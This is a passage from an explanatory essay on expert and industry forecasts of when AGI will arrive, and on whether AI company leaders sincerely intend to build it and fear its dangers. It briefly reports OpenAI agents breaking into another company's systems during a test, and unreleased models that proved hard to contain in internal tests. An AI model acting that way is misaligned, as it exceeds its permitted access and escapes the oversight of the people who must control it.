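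The real answers about jobs were somewhat like this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be much worse, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for when there would be a 50% chance of every job being automated was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski prefers to take the median of the curves and pool the questions about tasks and jobs. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so 2073 isn't a correction of the 2047 estimate. His most useful finding is that the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048.

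### The expert panel's forecast in 2026

The AI Impacts results are three years old. A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Its 339 experts include much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

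The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition, which has two parts:

- A commercially available AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how people performed in 2025.
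- Running the system costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is demanding, although it doesn't require robots. A system that beat professionals at most office work but couldn't run a business for a year wouldn't meet it, because managing a business is a non-physical occupation. Neither would a system that met every other condition but was used only by its maker.

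The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did, rather than asking directly when such a system would exist. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. The three-year difference between the groups is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' quartiles.

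The median forecast of AGI by 2050 applies only if the panel agrees this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. The institute's heading gives the date as "by 2050" without this condition. Multiplying the forecasts by the 80% chance that the panel does agree gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same person.

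Experts could easily argue for years about whether a system outperforms good lawyers at 90% of their work. Agreement should therefore come later than the technology itself, but the answers don't show how much later.

The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

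### Eight-hour software tasks

The panel also forecast AI models' *time horizons*, a much more concrete measure estimated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. LEAP asked about 80% success, for which the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

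| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already close to what all three groups expected for the end of the year.

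The longer forecasts imply that progress would then slow sharply. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, for which the experts allowed three years or more and the public about a decade. The public's forecast is also hard to reconcile with 2025 polling in which half of Americans said they expected expert-level AI within two years, since such an AI could surely do a day's programming.

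More recently, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). These horizons are the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, and many of the tasks are new. A model's horizon is shorter at 80% success, the panel's measure, so the 27-hour figure doesn't show that any model has reached the panel's eight hours.

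METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from May, it passed eight hours in about October 2026. If it grew half as fast, it will pass eight hours in early 2027. Both dates are earlier than the superforecasters' median forecast and far earlier than the experts'.

### A dispute about the panel's scenarios

Before the AGI question, the panel's best-known result was its forecast of three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely finds new ways to solve difficult problems. In the moderate one, it can take on software jobs of up to five days and run operational projects for executives. In the rapid one, it can surpass the best human minds, do years of research in days or weeks, and write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average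 expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

But the institute hadn't asked for the chance of each scenario. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the difference matters. In an example adapted from that post, an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

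0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

So her best answer is 36%, even though she gives rapid progress only a 23% chance. This answer is best only because the institute scored forecasts by their squared error. If it had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%.

Most respondents probably didn't work this out in the middle of a long questionnaire. One superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about probability, and others probably did too. The institute corrected its wording and now describes the 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that scoring a forecast about whether progress "was rapid" requires some way to decide, and a panel vote provides one. That is a good reason to include the question, but titotal is right that the institute should also have asked people for their own probabilities.

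Another critic objected that even the slow scenario contains a lot of progress. In it, AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less still had to choose one of the three scenarios. The institute's researchers replied that the question asked only for the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

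Part of the slow scenario is already out of date. In that scenario, scientific breakthroughs in 2030 still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories, but AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics in 2026. The part about household robots is not out of date.

### People who expect AGI much sooner

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the year by which AGI was 50% likely. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 2033, and the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036. Nobody gave a year later than 2045. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people.

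This definition includes physical work, which LEAP's doesn't. Several attendees said this made their dates later, one by one to three years. The definition is easier to meet in other ways, since it allows 10% of roles to remain human and doesn't require a panel to agree. Even so, differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap of 17 years or more.

Some company leaders give still earlier dates. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis expected AGI in "the next five to 10 years, possibly the lower end of that". By October 2026, he expected it within two to three years by his demanding definition, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. In November 2026, Shane Legg, another founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. This lower standard requires AI to do roughly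 the cognitive tasks that an ordinary person can.

| Who, and when | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
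| Superforecasters, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI can automate over 90% of 2025 roles | 50% by 2033 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

Independent forecasters can also give very early dates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. But forecasters whose best guess is early can still be very uncertain. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's leaders, gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and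 a 90% chance by 2195.

Academic researchers have been much more sceptical, at least about current methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers worked on it and consulted the wider community, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). In the accompanying survey, 76% of respondents said scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

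The question that produced the 76% was not about when AGI will arrive, though sceptics often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far off. A researcher could think scaling is unlikely to work and still expect AGI by 2032 through some new method. The term "current approach" is also unclear. If a company trains a larger model and adds a better memory, people would disagree about whether that is scaling or a new idea.

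### Who ends up in each group

A survey of AI safety leaders will tend to find early dates whatever the evidence is, because people who think AGI is a century away rarely spend their careers trying to make it safe. One critic of the summit survey guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to give a higher risk of catastrophe, though the correlation was weak.

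Company leaders are a self-selected group too, since few people start a company to build something they think is impossible. They also have money at stake. But they see new models months before outsiders do, so their early forecasts for AGI may partly reflect better information.

Academics have less to gain from an early date than company employees do, and less access to unreleased models. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of the 475 people in the AAAI survey were academics and 19% worked for companies. Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted never replied, and those with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, so the combined date depends on how many from each group reply.

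For LEAP, the institute looked for prominent experts whom policymakers might consult. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and these were rarely statistically significant. A panel with more engineers and fewer economists would therefore probably have given similar forecasts. The superforecasters were selected in the way most relevant to forecasting, because they earned the title by making accurate predictions. But those predictions were mostly about geopolitical questions, which usually resolve within months. LEAP's public group consists largely of unusually engaged participants in earlier research, so it may not be typical of the public.

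### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few forecasts whose outcomes are known, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050. But some of the events experts forecast have since happened, and recently they have tended to happen sooner than experts expected.

In 2022, experts expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI reached that level in July 2025, as Gizmodo noted in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to an AI-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute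 (FRI)*, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Researchers have also come to think that some of their forecasts were too optimistic. In the newer surveys, they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 AI Impacts survey.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one when LEAP asked experts in August and September 2025 whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports their answers.

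| Deadline | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), and a computer has checked the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

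However, AI hasn't yet met the question's exact terms. The question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports a solution. If humans were involved, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland notes that Clay waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. The only earlier prize took seven years.

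The Clay Institute therefore can't recognise the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028. A forecast of "no" for the end of 2027 will almost certainly count as correct, even though AI solved the problem in 2026. The 2030 question could resolve as yes or no, since a seven-year wait would last until 2033, and only the 2040 deadline leaves the Institute plenty of time to recognise the solution.

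A quarter of the experts gave a chance of 30% or less for 2040. One event can't refute a 30% forecast, because things with a 30% chance often happen, but this one happened very early, which counts against the forecast. A 30% chance spread evenly over the 15 years is about 2.3% a year, and an 81% chance is about 10%. The event was therefore more than four times as likely under the 81% forecast. Allowing for Clay's two-year wait makes little difference.

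The forecasters' reasons held up less well than their numerical forecasts. Some who gave low forecasts relied on Clay's rules, and they may still be right about 2030. Others said the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that current AI couldn't make. One specialist wrote that the current generation of AI didn't seem able to do this kind of creative mathematical work "at all".

Forecasters in the survey also had to decide whether to believe a company leader. In January 2025, Hassabis had said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". High forecasters often cited this as strong evidence, while low forecasters generally ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland said that Hassabis's statement was the biggest influence on his forecasts, which were 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and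 80% for 2040. Hassabis's date was wrong by only a few months, though a rival company was the first to solve one. Other leaders have been less accurate. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but the leading models of that year still couldn't store new long-term memories.

Success in mathematics doesn't show that AGI is near. Mathematics is unusually suitable for training AI because a computer can check a proof, which it can't do for a business plan. Experts could have been badly wrong about the Millennium problems and still be right about when AI will meet a definition of AGI that includes every non-physical occupation. But the panel gave the date 2050 in spring 2026, before either proof, so any panellist who chose a late date because AI couldn't do creative work now needs a different reason for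 it.

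## Whether AI company leaders mean to build AGI

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind very probably mean to build AGI. Several of them said so before they had anything to sell, and their companies have since set dates for it and raised huge sums to pursue it. It is harder to tell how much they fear AGI, because warning that a product is dangerous can also advertise it as powerful. Most of the evidence suggests that their fear is sincere and that they are continuing despite it.

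Someone who asks whether the companies "mean it" could be asking any of four things:

- whether the leaders are aiming at AGI
- whether they believe they can reach it
- whether they sincerely think it is dangerous
- whether they would go on despite the danger

A leader could treat AGI as a distant ideal, or could expect it soon and think it harmless. Evidence that a leader fears AGI also differs from evidence that the company can build it. An executive's warning about extinction is only weak evidence of the company's ability, and an enormous data centre is no evidence that anyone there is frightened.

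### What they said before they had products

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview, when DeepMind was a small start-up with no product, he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. His latest forecast, a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, is much the same. If he were shaping his forecasts to suit investors, he would probably have changed them more in 15 years.

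In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI that December, seven years before ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to trying to build safe AGI directly, though OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the founders' private messages public. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Altman wanted help from Musk, who was rich and already afraid of AI.

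A quarrel from September 2017 is better evidence. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, warned Musk that the company structure Musk wanted could leave him in sole control of AGI. Sutskever would have had little reason to risk a major donor's goodwill over this if he thought AGI would never be built.

The court papers also show an interest in money. In a 2017 journal entry, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. But a person can want both to get rich and to build AGI, just as a drug company can seek profit and still be developing a drug.

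### Dates and spending

Company leaders also talk as if they expect to succeed. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought "a country of geniuses in a data center" was just a few years away, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors.

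A dated target commits a company slightly more than a forecast does, because outsiders can see if the company misses it. In October 2025, OpenAI set targets of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that OpenAI had met the first target and was still aiming for the second. An automated AI researcher isn't AGI, because it wouldn't have to treat patients or run a shop, but its obvious use is to build more capable AI. A company that wanted only to sell chatbots might want one too, but it would have less reason to organise its research around that goal.

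Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. This shows that investors expect AI to be very valuable, but it doesn't show that anyone expects AGI. A company that expected to build only excellent coding assistants might buy many of the same chips.

Dwarkesh Podcast asks whether Anthropic is underinvesting in computing power, given how soon Amodei expects those geniuses. A sceptic can also argue that the companies spend too little, but a cautious company could expect AGI soon and still hold back. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will bring in $500 billion next year and a 30% chance that the money will come a year later. If it commits to paying $400 billion for computers next year, it has a 30% chance of going bankrupt just before it would have succeeded.

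### A definition measured in profits

Another objection is that AGI is too vague a goal to aim at. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", and Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". The strongest support for this objection is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology originally excluded AGI, so the companies needed to agree on what AGI was. In December 2024, The Information reported that they had settled on a financial definition the year before. OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total that its earliest investors were entitled to.

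This threshold has little to do with the charter's standard of most economically valuable work. Apple has made around $100 billion in a year, mostly from phones and services, so a company could conceivably reach the threshold with a popular assistant and a lot of advertising. A system could also meet the charter's definition but not the contract's, if rivals had similar systems and competition pushed its price down to the cost of running it.

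The clause settled when Microsoft's rights would end, so it doesn't show that OpenAI is aiming at profit and calling it AGI. Microsoft stood to lose from an early declaration and had good reason to insist on a high threshold that a court could check. Similarly, a buyer who wants a house may agree to a contract that treats it as complete when an inspector signs a certificate.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI and give Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. The bargaining is only slight evidence that both companies took AGI seriously, because lawyers often write clauses for unlikely events.

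The lack of an agreed definition of AGI makes it hard to decide when a company has built it, especially if the company's contracts depend on the answer. It matters much less for judging whether the company is trying to build it.

### Whether danger sells

Talk of AGI attracts investors and staff, and talk of its danger may attract them even more. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, found that the companies had spent five years emphasising risk to win over talented staff and investors, according to 80000_Hours (2026) in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*.

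Critics voiced this suspicion when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes a research engineer, Dylan Baker, who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it bluffing, though he told the magazine that most signatories meant well.

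There is some truth in this, but Axios concluded that advertising with fear frightens consumers even though it helps with fundraising. Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively, and several chief executives privately said they were nervous about a movement to ban AI. The order of events also counts against the idea that talk of extinction created the boom. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush made people worry.

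If warnings about AI reliably made money, more companies would issue them, but most large technology firms have played down the danger. In 2023, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid. Jensen Huang, whose chip company Nvidia has profited from the AI boom as much as anyone, compared AI to a microwave oven.

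However, these firms have different incentives from a start-up. A company with no revenue needs an extraordinary story, while Amazon already has a huge business that regulators could damage. Their calm shows that not every AI company uses alarm to sell its products, but OpenAI's warnings could still have been partly salesmanship.

Altman's record is the best evidence for the sceptics. In June 2015, he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023, with OpenAI selling to millions of people, he thought we would not all go extinct and were heading for "the best world ever". His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction. Amodei also wrote a long essay that year about how well things could go. They may have become more hopeful, or investors and lawyers may have made them careful. If commercial pressure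 can soften a warning, it can presumably also strengthen one, so we should give less weight to their public statements, whether alarming or reassuring.

The warnings then came back. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January Amodei warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI, and by November OpenAI was calling for limits on superintelligence. By then Anthropic and OpenAI could both raise money easily, though a sceptic can point to their plans to sell shares to the public. A more direct explanation is that the models had become more dangerous. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test.

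### Whether warnings bring rules that suit the companies

Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei called for slower progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares, had just had two profitable quarters and was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. A limit on the speed of progress would benefit the leading company. Amodei's essay gives Karpf some support, since it recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

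This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, even if Amodei is sincere, but it fits the record less well as an explanation of the warnings. When California considered binding safety rules in 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed them. Anthropic later backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei now wants mandatory technical testing like that required for aircraft. California's law puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens the incumbents most. Compulsory testing could instead favor incumbents, because a $50 million test that Anthropic can easily afford could ruin a start-up.

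Other critics think the warnings are meant to prevent regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies draw attention to future harms, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the companies look like the only people who can control their creations. Tobacco companies, by contrast, defended themselves by asking for more research into present harms. Kayser-Bril also notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it.

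That point is damaging to Musk, who signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, the same year. It doesn't apply to Altman or Amodei, who didn't sign the letter. Two months later they signed a different statement, which didn't include a request to stop anything.

### An experiment on distraction

Kayser-Bril's argument assumes that people who worry about extinction will worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people from an opt-in panel between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

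Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news in the style of the New York Times. One group read about catastrophic risks, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

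The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale of 1 to 5 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of *immediate* harms. The last column is the chance of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many tests Hoes and Gilardi ran.

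| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of these results suggests that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. Its p-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The only clear effect was in the first study, where extinction headlines made people slightly more concerned about immediate harms. In the third study, people in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

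So reading about extinction doesn't seem to displace people's other worries, at least in the first few minutes. But a legislature has limited time, and a minister who spends a year on superintelligence may well have no time left for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show how such warnings affect funding or regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's main example is about policymakers. The president of the European Commission repeated the extinction statement in September 2023 and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. The experiment also can't show what the companies intended, since they could have hoped to distract people and failed.

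### The dispute over Evan Hubinger's statement

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

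Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

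Many people saw the statement as either a disastrous gaffe or calculated fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) described the statement as officially sanctioned and called it "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Amodei didn't disown the statement, and paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

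But Hubinger's second sentence is poor marketing. Critics describe a sales pitch that AI is immensely powerful and that only a careful company like Anthropic can make it safe. Hubinger supported the first claim but undermined the second, shortly before investors were to decide what the company was worth.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argued that the public will take "10%" from Anthropic's alignment lead as an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a fair criticism of the figure's reliability, but it doesn't show whether Hubinger believes it. People with less commercial interest in AI have given similar figures, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction.

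Coxon gave up money to leave Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been there for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their value. Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

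Several of the harshest critics don't dispute that the people giving these warnings are sincere. Jacobin doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and Serazio says a warning can be both alarm and advertising, whether or not anyone intends it. These critics object to what the warnings do for the companies, but don't go as far as calling the fear an act.

### Going on despite the danger

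People wonder why anyone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone would keep working on it. Amodei answers that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Coxon described the same reasoning among researchers, who see the hazards but continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Suppose a leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company gets to superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. Joining the race then looks like a duty, even though a 10% chance is horrible. But this reasoning works only if someone else really would build superintelligence, the leader's company really is more careful, and its joining doesn't make everyone else hurry. If the extra competition raises both risks by 15 points, the chance of catastrophe is 25% even if the careful company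 wins, which is worse than the 20% chance if it had stayed out.

Anybody can use this argument. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly to keep Google from building AGI first, and Amodei left OpenAI to found a more careful company. Jacobin calls the risk "the justification" for building AGI, and critics and the companies nearly agree on this point. These leaders think the danger is the reason they should be the ones to build AGI, so it doesn't deter them.

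AI company leaders' recent proposals are about how fast to develop AI. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Altman agreed within days (Reece (2026), *Pacing the frontier*). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

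On 30 November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that OpenAI also promised in the statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The two positions are consistent, but the promise will matter only when someone has to decide whether control is at stake, and OpenAI hasn't had to give anything up for it yet.

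Some of the companies' own staff doubt that their leaders would stop. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in a second *Scoop* in November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were.

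A sceptic might suspect that a marketing department leaked the phrase "too powerful to release", since the sources are anonymous and many of them presumably own shares. But the sources also accused their bosses of being ready to put profit before people's lives, which no marketing department would want. Some public evidence supports the claim about power, since an unreleased version of Claude produced November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

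Both companies replied to the report. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

### What a bluffing company would do

A company could bluff about wanting AGI or about fearing it. Either way, its public statements are weak evidence, because a bluffer would make them too. Suppose a sincere company has an 80% chance of issuing warnings and a bluffing one has a 60% chance. Someone who initially thought sincerity and bluffing equally likely should be only 57% confident that the company is sincere after hearing a warning. Things that would hurt a bluffer, or that a bluffer would find hard to arrange, are better evidence.

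| Sign | What a bluffer would probably do | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Keep them vague | OpenAI set September 2026 and March 2028 |
| Private messages | Treat AGI as a slogan | OpenAI's founders quarrelled over who would control it |
| Leaks and resignations | Staff reveal that the goal or the fear is for show | Staff say that the models are too powerful and the race too fast |
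| Outside inspection | Refuse it | Both companies have let in outside evaluators, with some limits |
| Warnings that become inconvenient | Drop them | Altman softened his by 2023; stronger ones returned in 2026 |
| Sacrifices for safety | Make none | Coxon gave up shares; Anthropic reports one delay |

Leaks are the most convincing sign that the leaders of AI companies mean to build AGI. These companies employ thousands of people, some of whom leave angry, and if the goal were fake, nearly all of them would have to be fooled or keep quiet. Coxon spent three years doing research at two of the companies and left accusing both of racing to superintelligence. An employee who knew the goal was fake could have told a much more damaging story.

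Outside inspection is a newer sign of leaders' intentions and harder to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations and reserved the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays. A company with nothing impressive to show would be unwise to give METR this access, but one that only pretended to care about safety might risk it if it thought the redactions would protect it.

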